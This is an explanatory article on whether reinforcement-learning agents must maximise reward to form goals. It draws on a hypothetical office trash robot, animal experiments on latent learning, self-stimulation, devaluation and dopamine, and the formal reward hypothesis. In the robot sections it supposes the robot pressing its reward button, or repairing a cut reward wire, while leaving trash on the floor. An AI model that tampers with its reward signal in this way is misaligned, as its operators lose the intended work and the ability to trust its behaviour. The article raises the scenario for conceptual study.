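# Whether agents must optimise reward to acquire goals

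## Reward, value estimates and goals: what the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, a training process scores its actions with a number called the reward, and the process then adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to teach programs to play Go and video games, to control robots, and to help train the large language models behind chatbots.

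Introductions to the subject usually give such a program a single goal, to collect as much reward as possible. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its tutorial, puts it that way, and so does the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This defines the problem an engineer sets, but it could be false as a claim about what the trained program ends up pursuing. The program might come to pursue reward itself or whatever usually brought reward, or it might pursue nothing and only repeat movements that were once rewarded. Perhaps some programs and animals acquire goals without any reward.

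An example helps distinguish the possibilities. A robot with a camera and an arm moves about an office. A person watches and presses a button whenever the robot drops a piece of trash into the bin, and each press sends a reward of 1 to the computer that trains the robot. The button is behind a locked door for months, until somebody leaves the door open.

### The basic terms

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the robot's control program, and the environment is everything the agent acts on. The environment is usually defined to include the machinery that computes reward, so the button is part of it, like any other object in the robot's world. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one run from a starting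 point to an end, such as from leaving the charging dock to putting a can in the bin.

Rewards can arrive at any step of an episode, and early ones generally count for more. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer picks. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with γ at 0.99, in which an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a return of 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. A two-step detour therefore lowers the robot's return by about 0.02, which gives it a small incentive to be quick. With γ at 0.9 these returns would be 0.21 and 0.17, and with γ at 0 the robot would get credit only for the drop itself.

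The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there, given its policy. Suppose that from a certain doorway the robot bins a can in 15 steps half the time and otherwise fails. The return is 0.86 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, so the value of the doorway is 0.43. The robot has no direct access to that value, but it may have a value estimate, which is a learned prediction of the return. This estimate can be badly off early in training or in a room the robot has never entered.

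### Where reward enters the learning

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides learning methods by whether they use a model of the environment. It then divides model-free methods by whether the policy follows from value estimates or has its own parameters. This section focuses on the point at which each family uses the reward.

In a value-based method, the agent learns an estimate for every action in every state. It has no separate policy and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the method moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new figure, which is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Suppose the robot's estimate for carrying a can into the corridor is 0.50, this action brings no reward, and the best estimate in the corridor is 0.80. With a discount factor of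 0.99, the new figure is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79. A method that moves a tenth of the way raises the estimate to about 0.53. Over many episodes, the reward for the button press raises the estimates for earlier and earlier steps, from the bin back to the dock. Once training stops, the robot chooses actions using its estimates, without using the reward.

A policy gradient method changes the policy directly. After the robot runs an episode, the method adds up the rewards that followed each action and adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by above-average returns become more likely in similar situations. Reward determines the direction and size of the change to the network, but the network need not receive it as an input. Many versions add a critic, a separate network whose value estimates make the training updates less noisy, but the finished policy can run without it.

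Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that policy gradient methods still need value for learning, though not for acting. In the simplest version, the observed return is a single sample of an action's value, which the method uses for an update and then discards. Replacing the return with the immediate reward would generally train a worse policy. The trash robot, for example, earns nothing when it picks up a can, so only dropping the can would get any credit. The substitution is safe in problems where choices have no later consequences, and Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of such problems in behavioural experiments has misled people about what the learning signal is.

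A planning method uses a model of the environment, which the engineer supplies or the agent learns. The agent tries out sequences of actions in the model, scores the imagined results and acts on the best. The decision itself therefore depends on something like reward, which may be the true reward function, a learned prediction of reward, or a value estimate applied where the search stops. *Reward Function Design*, a primer, notes that when an agent pairs a policy with a critic, far-sighted plans are generally scored by the learned value function rather than the true reward. Training brings the two closer together, but they diverge in conditions unlike those of training. For example, a robot that has never had its gripper near the button may have a very poor estimate of the value of pressing it.

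### Three things that go by the name of reward

The word "reward" also has several meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean the signal, which is the number the training process computes, such as the 1 given when the button is pressed. It can mean the designer's criterion of success, which for the robot's owner is a clean office. It can also mean something the agent might want and make an effort to get.

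*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested reward signals that differed from the designers' criterion. In the experiment, a simulated bird hunted worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The designers' criterion was the number of worms eaten per step. The bird could see a worm only from the same square, and its planner had no memory of which corridors it had just found empty. With the designers' criterion as its reward, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or roughly one every 116,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 0.0060 per step. Sorg and colleagues then searched for a better reward. The best one they found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird had not recently done in that spot. With this reward, the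 bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, about one every 13 steps. A bird whose planner could keep track of where the worm might be ate 0.1153 per step.

So a designer who wants X may do far better by rewarding something other than X. This result depends on the bird's limits. In a companion experiment, where the bird could see the whole grid, the designers' criterion worked well as a reward once the bird could plan eight steps ahead. The paper also does not test whether an agent's goal is to maximise its reward, because it defines the goal that way. That definition is reasonable for this bird, whose planner adds up the reward when it compares plans. It is much less clearly reasonable for a policy gradient agent, which may not compute such a sum.

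Readers can make the same mistake with the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals can be well thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) treat the hypothesis as an assumption that holds only under certain conditions, and point out that preferences are another language for describing goals. But even if the hypothesis were fully correct, it would mean only that goals can be written down as rewards, not that an agent trained on a reward signal wants that signal.

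Even "the robot wants reward" is ambiguous. When a can lands in the bin, the person notices and presses the button, a 1 appears in the training computer's memory, and the robot's weights change. These events always occur together during training, and the robot could in principle learn to pursue any of them. After training, they can easily occur separately. If someone cuts the wire between the button and the computer and the robot knows it, a robot that wants the button pressed will keep pressing it, while one that wants the 1 to appear in memory will try to repair the wire.

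### What counts as having a goal

The standard mathematics does little to define a goal inside an agent. Abel and colleagues observe that the field agrees on a formal model of an environment, the Markov decision process (a set of states, with rules for how actions lead from one to the next and what reward follows), but not on a model of an agent. The working test therefore has to be behavioural. In the sense used here, an agent has a goal if it reaches the same target state from starting points it has not met before, and by other routes when something blocks the usual one.

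If the robot always starts from the same dock and the bin always stands in the same corner, a fixed series of turns and arm movements will earn full reward. If the bin is then moved a metre, a robot that has learned only those movements will drop the can where the bin used to be. A robot that finds the bin in its new place, steers around a chair and picks up a can it has fumbled is pursuing a goal. Pursuing a goal is a matter of degree. A thermostat can bring a room back to the same temperature after a window has been open, but it can do nothing about a broken heater. The wider the range of disturbances an agent can overcome, the more the word "goal" helps predict its behaviour.

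Passing the test does not show which goal the agent has. Suppose the office had one bin, a red one by the window. A robot would behave the same way whether its goal was trash in the bin, trash in something red, trash by the window or a press of the button. An experimenter can rule out some of these candidates by using a blue bin or moving the bin away from the window, but some other candidate will always fit the observations. The same problem arises mathematically. If reward is the same whatever the agent does, every policy is optimal, so behaviour alone cannot establish which reward it serves, however purposeful it looks. In practice, the best an experimenter can do is choose the simplest goal that keeps predicting the agent's behaviour in new conditions.

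Ignorance confuses matters too. A robot that ignores the button may not want reward, or it may have no idea what the button does.

### The robot reaches the button

The question about reward and goals combines three questions: whether training must optimise reward for goals to arise, whether the resulting agent must optimise reward, and whether an agent must keep estimating value to pursue a goal. Evidence on one of these can easily be mistaken for evidence on another.

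Suppose the office has a second robot, which engineers trained to imitate recordings of people tidying up and which has never received a reward. If goals arise only from training that optimises reward, this robot has learned only movements. It will fail when the bin moves, and it will ignore the open door to the button. If goals can arise in other ways, the robot may follow the bin around the office, but it will still ignore the button unless the people in the recordings pressed it. The robot's response to the moved bin is therefore a much better test of whether goals require reward training than its response to the button.

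The button matters most to the question of whether a reward-trained agent must itself optimise reward. If it must, then the original robot, once it knows what a press does, will press the button and leave the trash on the floor. It will choose a press with no can in the bin over a can in the bin with no press. If it need not optimise reward, the robot may go on binning trash, and may care about the button roughly as much as it cares about the light switch. If training is still running, a robot that leans on the button by accident receives a reward, and the update makes leaning on the button more likely, whatever the robot was pursuing before. (The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy in the end assume that the agent tries every action often enough.) So what the robot does when it first reaches the button, with learning switched off, is better evidence about its existing goals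 than what it does after a week of presses.

The question about value estimates concerns what happens if the wire is cut and the robot carries on working without reward. A value-based robot that is still learning might start with an estimate of 1 for dropping a can into the bin. Each unrewarded drop lowers that estimate by 10% of its current value, so after twenty drops it is down to 0.12, and binning will soon have no advantage over standing still. If every goal depends on up-to-date estimates in this way, any robot should drift off the task like this. If not, a robot with a fixed policy network and no critic could go on binning trash for years without reward.

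A robot that relies on value estimates won't necessarily press the button, either. It will press if its estimate for pressing is higher than its estimate for binning. But it never pressed the button in training, so its estimate for pressing depends on how the network generalises and could be low. If the robot is still learning, one chance press would start to correct the estimate. Otherwise, it could need its value estimates for every decision and still never press the button.

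Part of the disagreement about value is over what counts as the agent. OpenAI remarks that people often say "policy" when they mean "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." Fox and Loewenstein use a much broader definition, in which a policy gradient agent is the entire algorithm, including the part that updates the network. That definition suits an animal, which learns all its life, better than a robot whose makers froze its weights before shipping it, because the shipped robot doesn't include the part that needed value.

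## Animal experiments on reward and goals, from 1930

Psychologists argued about whether animals need reward to acquire goals long before engineers could train robots. The argument started from the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike proposed after watching cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) summarises the law as a rule of trial and error in which actions that lead to pleasant outcomes become more likely and actions that lead to unpleasant ones become less likely. Policy gradient methods train neural networks in much the same way.

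The law only requires reward to strengthen a link between a situation and a movement, so the cat doesn't have to know what its actions achieve. In the first half of the twentieth century, stimulus-response theorists explained learned behaviour through such links, and *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to the muscles. On their view, a rat that runs straight to the food in a maze has learned a chain of turns, and it is heading for the food only in the sense that those turns lead there.

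### A maze learned without food

The psychologist Edward Tolman disagreed, and in 1930 he and Charles Honzik published an experiment that was hard to fit into the switchboard picture. They ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day. The first group found food in the goal box every day, and their errors fell steadily. The second never found food and kept making many errors. The third found the goal box empty for ten days, then found food there from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on the original data, shows this third group's errors falling sharply on day 12, after a single meal there. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they did as well that day as the rats that had been fed every day.

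A learner that relied only on stored value estimates would have trouble with this. If it updated them like the value-based robot, each meal would carry credit back by only one more junction, so in a maze with ten junctions the rat would need about ten meals before the first junction had a useful estimate. A method that credits the whole run at once would be faster, but it would also credit every blind alley the rat wandered into on day 11. A rat that already knew the maze's layout would need to learn only where the food was.

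Tolman concluded that the unfed rats had formed a "cognitive map". He called this kind of learning latent because it had no visible effect until the rats had a use for it. Ormrod (2008) infers that learning differs from change in behaviour, and that reinforcement may matter less to learning than behaviourists had thought.

Relief at being lifted out of the maze after each trial may have rewarded the unfed rats, but the rats that never found food presumably felt the same relief, and they kept making errors. A more important limit is that the unfed rats showed little sign of having a destination. They learned the maze without food, but they didn't head for the goal box until it held something they wanted, and they were already hungry when the experiment began. Tolman and Honzik's result is therefore good evidence that an animal can learn how to reach a place without reward, but much weaker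 evidence that it can come to want to be there without reward.

### Pressing a lever for brain stimulation

The best evidence that animals pursue the reward signal itself came from James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954. They implanted electrodes deep in the brains of rats and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief current. Some rats with electrodes in certain places, notably the septal area, pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, though it brought no food, water or anything else of use. When Olds and Milner switched off the current, the rats soon stopped. This looks a lot like the trash robot pressing its button instead of picking up cans.

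It is less clear whether the rats pressed because they expected and wanted the current, or because it acted as a training signal that strengthened whatever they had just done. Both explanations fit the constant pressing and the quick stop, since a learner that updates fast will also give up fast. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, separate "liking" (how pleasant something is), "wanting" (how strongly it or its cues attract) and learning, and argue that the three can occur separately. An electrode could therefore drive wanting or learning without the rat enjoying anything.

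The rats also had to feel the current before they would work for it. They resemble the trash robot after a week of presses, not the robot that has just found the door open. Self-stimulation therefore shows that direct access to something like the reward signal can take over an animal's behaviour, but not that the rats were already pursuing that signal when they ate or drank.

### Spoiling the food

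In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test of whether an animal acts to get a particular outcome. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind without pressing. The experimenters then made each rat averse to one kind by following it with an injection that causes nausea. Finally, they gave the lever back but delivered no pellets. Rats that had become averse to the pellets they used to press for pressed less than rats that had become averse to the other kind.

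This design, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, depends on withholding the pellets during the test. A rat might have a stored estimate of the value of pressing, formed when the pellets were good, and falling ill away from the lever would not change it. If the experimenters had delivered spoiled pellets during the test, even a rat with only that estimate would have learned to press less. Without pellets, a rat can cut back only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces these pellets and that they are now disgusting. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if the animal cuts back in this test, and a habit if it carries on regardless.

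Rats act both from goals and from habit. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, note that extensively trained rats often keep responding after the outcome has been devalued. The usual explanation is that a planning (model-based) system controls behaviour early on, and stored (model-free) values take over later. Dayan and Berridge also offer another reading, in which a heavily trained rat still predicts an outcome, but a less specific one, such as "tasty food" rather than this particular pellet. Such a rat would also keep pressing after devaluation, so persistence alone doesn't prove habit.

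A rat that passes the test stops pressing for the spoiled pellet specifically. This shows that it was working for that pellet, not just repeating a rewarded press or working for reward in general.

### Dopamine as an error in predicted reward

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, the family of methods behind the value-based robot's step-by-step updates. The prediction error is the gap between the old estimate and the figure it moves towards:

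δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the value estimate for the current state, and rₜ and γ are the reward and the discount factor, as before. The learner adds a fraction α (alpha) of the error to the old estimate.

In one example, a monkey sees a light and one step later gets juice worth 1, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the estimated value of the moment before it appears stays close to zero.

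| Trial | Estimate for the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Later trial, juice withheld | 1 | 0.99 | −1 |

Over the trials, the prediction error moves from the juice to the light. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in the midbrain of macaques behave almost exactly this way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the task, in which the animals pressed a lever in response to a small light and received juice. Most of the recorded neurons (55% to 80%, according to Dudhabhate and Costa) fired more at unexpected juice or at a cue that predicted it. Their firing didn't change when fully expected juice arrived, and it fell when the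 juice failed to come.

Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light because the food causes no prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa describe how Steinberg and colleagues used light-sensitive proteins to activate rats' dopamine neurons in this situation. The rats then learned about the added cue. Inhibiting the neurons had the opposite effect, as a disappointing reward would.

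In the temporal-difference account, dopamine is the error, a signal for changing estimates, although popular descriptions often call it the brain's reward. Nothing in the formula makes that signal the animal's goal. Juice that an animal fully expects produces no error when it arrives, but the animal still has reason to drink it. The temporal-difference account also suggests why Olds and Milner's rats kept pressing the lever. If the current imitated a positive error that no prediction could cancel, each press would raise the estimated value of pressing, without limit. Some researchers explain drug addiction in a similar way.

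### A cue for salt

Under the temporal-difference account, a cue that has only ever come before something unpleasant has a negative estimated value, which should stay negative until the animal experiences something better. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this prediction with 12 rats.

The experimenters ran a tube into each rat's mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rat received a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. When a lever on the opposite side slid out, the rat received a squirt of sugar water, and when a control lever slid out, it received nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect on the squirts. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes flattening themselves against the far wall.

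After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, which none of them had ever experienced. The next day the levers came out again, with no squirts. Although the rats had only ever found strong salt disgusting, they approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they went on ignoring the control lever.

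Later on the day of the test, the rats tasted the salt water and this time liked it. A stored estimate should have kept some of that good experience. But in a second test five days later, when the rats had recovered their sodium and hadn't tasted the strong solution again, they found the salt lever partly repulsive. A stored estimate therefore gives the wrong prediction both when the lever became attractive and when it became repulsive again.

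This is strong evidence against the idea that motivation always depends on values learned from past reward. It is weaker evidence about goals in the sense of the previous section. Nibbling a metal lever doesn't get a rat any salt, and the experiment didn't test whether the rats would find another route around an obstacle. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that in earlier experiments, sodium-starved rats that had to choose an action that used to produce salt often failed until they had tasted salt while sodium-starved. In other experiments, rats did press more on a lever associated with salt, or return to a place where they had encountered it. The rats also didn't create a goal from nothing, since rats have an evolved appetite for salt.

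### Recomputing value on the spot

Defenders of value can reply that a model-based learner predicts what the lever leads to and then evaluates that outcome in its present condition, rather than looking up the lever's value. Berridge himself helped to write this reply. He and Dayan argue that the rats must have learned that the outcome was salty as well as unpleasant, because otherwise they couldn't have changed their behaviour towards the salt lever without also changing it towards the sugar lever.

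An ordinary planner would still fail here. It would correctly predict saltiness, check its memory for how good saltiness is, and find only disgust. The rat needs some signal that salt would be good now, before it has tried any. Robinson and Berridge use an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) that adds the logarithm of a bodily factor, κ (kappa), to the learned value of the cue. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the value doesn't change. If the learned value is −1 and κ rises to 10, the total becomes −1 + 2.3, or 1.3, and the cue attracts the rat. The equation describes the reversal well enough, but κ has to rise for salt and not for sugar, so the rat still needs to know which cue goes with which taste.

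*Reward Bases* (2024) describes a simpler learner with the same flexibility. It stores a separate value estimate for each type of reward and weights the estimates by its current needs. Suppose the salt lever predicts one unit of salt and no sugar. With a weight of −1 on salt, the lever's value is −1. When sodium runs low and the weight changes to +1, the lever's value immediately becomes +1, while the sugar lever's value stays the same. This learner uses stored estimates without planning, so the salt result rules out a single stored value for each cue but not stored values altogether. Some theorists derive the weights, or reward itself, from how far the body is from its set points.

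Dopamine responses also depend on the body's needs. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the taste of salt normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below baseline, but after sodium depletion it produced peaks larger than those for sugar. This could be a direct response to the taste. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), Robke, Arbab and colleagues let rats eat their fill and found that the dopamine response to a food cue dropped quickly, before the rats had experienced the cue together with the unwanted food. So the signal at the centre of the stored-value account seems to depend partly on values the brain has just recomputed.

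The reply succeeds, but it changes the claim. An animal doesn't need an up-to-date stored estimate of the reward a cue will bring, though it may still need to compute some kind of value when it chooses.

### Choosing without values

Some researchers doubt even that, and one of their arguments concerns habits, which computational models usually explain by stored values. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2018) built a model in which an action becomes habitual simply because the animal repeats it. Suppose the strength of a habit starts at 0 and each press of a lever moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After ten presses the strength is 0.65, and after fifty it is above 0.99. The pellets aren't part of the calculation, so spoiling them doesn't change the habit, and longer training strengthens it, as in the devaluation experiments. The model also explains why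 animals and people tend to repeat their last choice even when it has no advantage.

The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) points out that the researchers used a computer simulation rather than living animals. They showed that repetition could produce these patterns, but not that it does. An animal that only repeated its past actions would also need some other process to start it pressing the lever. A habit of this kind isn't a goal, because the animal would repeat the same movement even after the lever had been moved.

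Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, also question whether goal-seeking choice depends on comparing learned values. They argue that policy gradient models explain a range of behavioural and neural findings more simply than models that make such comparisons. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, make the broadest case, disputing the idea that the brain puts every option on a single scale, a "common currency", and picks the highest. For example, a thirsty person can prefer an orange to a car without assigning a value to either.

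They illustrate the alternative with four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, always taking the third action. This is optimal, but the weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first. Values inferred from this learner's preferences would therefore be wrong.

Hayden and Niv also cite experiments on people. Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had subjects learn which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. When the subjects later chose between the poorer winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the losing one. Judged by the options' values, this is a mistake. The choice makes sense if people had learned "choose this" and "avoid that" within each pair and carried the preference over. But models that rescale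 values to their context can explain some related effects, so findings like this don't settle the matter.

Coddington and colleagues (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, fitted both kinds of model to data from nine mice that were learning to collect a reward after a cue. The policy learner fitted better, though both models had the same number of adjustable parameters. Experiments that manipulated dopamine also favoured a model in which dopamine sets how fast the policy changes rather than serving as the error itself.

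Fox and Loewenstein's objection that policy gradient methods still need value for learning also applies to these models. They add that in the simple versions the animal must remember a whole sequence of actions until the outcome is known, while a value-based learner can update at every step. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hayden and Niv define value as the worth of a single item on a common scale, not as the expected sum of future rewards, and one of their main examples of a brain-like policy learner includes a critic that estimates that sum for each state. They also accept that the brain can compute values when it has to, but deny that it does so routinely.

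The neural evidence is hard to interpret for a related reason. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, respond more to better options, and Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, treats it as established that this region represents reward value. Hayden and Niv argue that in the original study the response to an option was low when it was paired with something better and high when it was paired with something worse, which looks more like a preference between the options than a value assigned to each. They propose a stricter test. If these neurons encode value on a common scale, two new cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one cue for 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had run this test.

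### Dopamine experiments since 2025

Miller and colleagues' idea of learning by repetition now has some support from live animals. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, which receives input from the auditory cortex, followed the mice's movements and hardly responded to reward.

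The signal behaved like an error in predicting the animal's own action. If a mouse expects to go left with a probability of 0.5 and does so, the error is 0.5, but once it expects this with a probability of 0.95, the error is 0.05. The dopamine response shrank as the mice learned, grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, and didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the experimenters stimulated dopamine release there, the mice became biased towards repeating the choice they had paired with it.

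Mice have a teaching signal that works without value, but Greenstreet and colleagues say it can't support reward-guided learning on its own. In their model, the mouse first learns the right action from ordinary reward prediction errors, and action prediction errors then strengthen it. This supports a value-free account of how a mouse keeps a behaviour, but not of how it acquires one.

Other recent results favour the older account. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) finds that stimulating dopamine neurons after an action creates a representation of value elsewhere in the brain. Earlier work had shown only that the stimulation makes the animal repeat the action. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* (2025) reports that, in a foraging task, dopamine responses were larger for rewards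 that came later in a patch, when they were less likely, as a reward prediction error would require. The responses also depended on how rich the surroundings were, so the error seems to be relative to context.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, examined the kind of learning that Tolman studied. Rats first learned that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved, and only later learned about food. Without reward, every term in the temporal-difference formula is zero, so the error is also zero. But dopamine release in two regions of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, just as it later tracked errors in predicting reward. In the final test, dopamine in one of those regions, the nucleus accumbens, also reflected value that the rats could only have inferred. If the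 same happens in a maze, the dopamine signal that neuroscientists had taken to be about reward could have helped Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats learn its layout.

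## How reward maximisation became the definition of a goal, 1989 to 2022

The modern theory of reinforcement learning also grew partly out of the study of animals. Biologists often calculate the best behaviour for an animal in its surroundings. In his PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), Christopher Watkins asked how the animal might learn that behaviour from experience. He modelled the animal's choices as a Markov decision process and described reinforcement learning as learning to control such a process step by step. The thesis included the Q-learning algorithm, a value-based method like the trash robot's. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls showing a draft to Barto and Sutton, then publishing two papers with them that related their own methods to the same framework.

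In that framework, a solution is a policy with the highest expected return, so solving the problem requires maximising reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook goes further in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, describing a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This claim about the agent doesn't follow from the definition of the problem.

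### What the reward hypothesis claims

The broadest version of the idea is the reward hypothesis, which *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits to Sutton (2004) and Michael Littman (2017). It holds that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", called reward. A scalar is a single number, so the hypothesis rules out separate scores for, say, safety and speed. "Expected" means averaged over chance, and "cumulative" means added up over time.

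The reward hypothesis is a claim that goals can be expressed as rewards. Suppose an office's owner wants clean floors and quiet afternoons. If the hypothesis is right, some reward function will give one policy a higher average total reward than another exactly when the owner would prefer that policy. What a robot trained on those rewards comes to want is a separate question.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains the hypothesis's great importance to artificial intelligence using the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If every goal comes down to collecting reward, then a good enough method of collecting reward is all the field needs.

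### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their claim is about the abilities that appear when an agent pursues any one goal represented by rewards. They distinguished it from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent every goal.

Silver and colleagues think that maximising almost any reward in a rich environment would require many abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it cached them and mislead other squirrels about the location. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects may need to sort pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps start a company to collect pebbles. Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go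 from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It developed openings, shapes and tactics that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

"Reward is Enough" also conjectures that an agent good at learning to maximise reward by trial and error would become generally intelligent in a rich enough environment. The paper offers no guarantee about how quickly this would happen. It argues that imitation is unlikely to replace trial and error, since a large dataset of squirrels collecting nuts probably would not show how to build a nut harvester.

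All of this could be right even if the squirrel doesn't want to maximise anything. A squirrel that wants to be full will hide nuts, but so will one that just likes hiding nuts. If both do it equally well, both "can be understood as" maximising reward. Silver and colleagues make a similar distinction in their account of evolution. Natural selection favours reproductive success, but they suggest that the animals it produces may learn from a different, internal reward.

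### When preferences can be written as reward

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Since chance affects what happens, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. They require the preferences to satisfy five axioms.

Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles, so an agent that prefers a clean floor to a dusty one and a dusty floor to a wet one must prefer clean to wet. Independence means that combining two options with the same third outcome, at the same probability, doesn't change which is preferred. If the agent prefers a clean floor to a dusty one, it must also prefer a coin toss between a clean floor and a broken lamp to a coin toss between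 a dusty floor and a broken lamp. Continuity means that if the agent ranks a dusty floor between a clean one and a wet one, there is some probability at which it is indifferent between a dusty floor for certain and a gamble between clean and wet.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when they rank gambles by the average of some numerical utility. The change in utility at each step can then serve as a kind of reward. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which a real agent or its trainer may be unable to remember in full.

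The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, allows the reward to depend on the latest observation and action alone. Researchers call such a reward Markov. If the same first step t comes before two different histories, the gap in preference between them must shrink by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The utility of a history h with t placed in front of it is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Suppose that a history in which the robot bins a can has a utility of 1, and one in which it drops the can on the floor has a utility of 0.4. If the same corridor crossing is added before both, with a reward of −0.1 and γ of 0.9, the utilities become 0.8 and 0.26, and the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.54. The crossing can change both utilities, but it can't reverse their order. A goal such as "do something different from last time" violates the axiom, because the first step determines which continuation is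 better.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward and a discount function exist for a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The discount may vary from step to step, so the theorem covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever.

They then distinguish subjective goals from objective ones. In the subjective case, the preferences belong to the agent that does the maximising. In the objective case, they belong to a designer, who may see things that the agent can't. Nearly all engineering involves objective goals. In that case, the theorem guarantees that the office's owner can write down a suitable reward, but it doesn't establish what the robot will want after training.

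### Goals that reward cannot express

No Markov reward function can express certain simple tasks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues describe one with two states and two actions, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between two rooms, vacuuming or mopping in each. To wear the two tools evenly, its owner wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, but doesn't mind which room is vacuumed and which is mopped. Let v₁ and m₁ be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping the first room, and v₂ and m₂ the rewards for the second.

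| Policy | Acceptable? | Discounted reward for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the first, mop the second | Yes | v₁ + γm₂ |
| Mop the first, vacuum the second | Yes | m₁ + γv₂ |
| Vacuum both | No | v₁ + γv₂ |
| Mop both | No | m₁ + γm₂ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to v₁ + m₁ + γ(v₂ + m₂), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies can't both have higher values than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the owner chooses. Adding more rounds doesn't change this, because it multiplies every value by the same amount.

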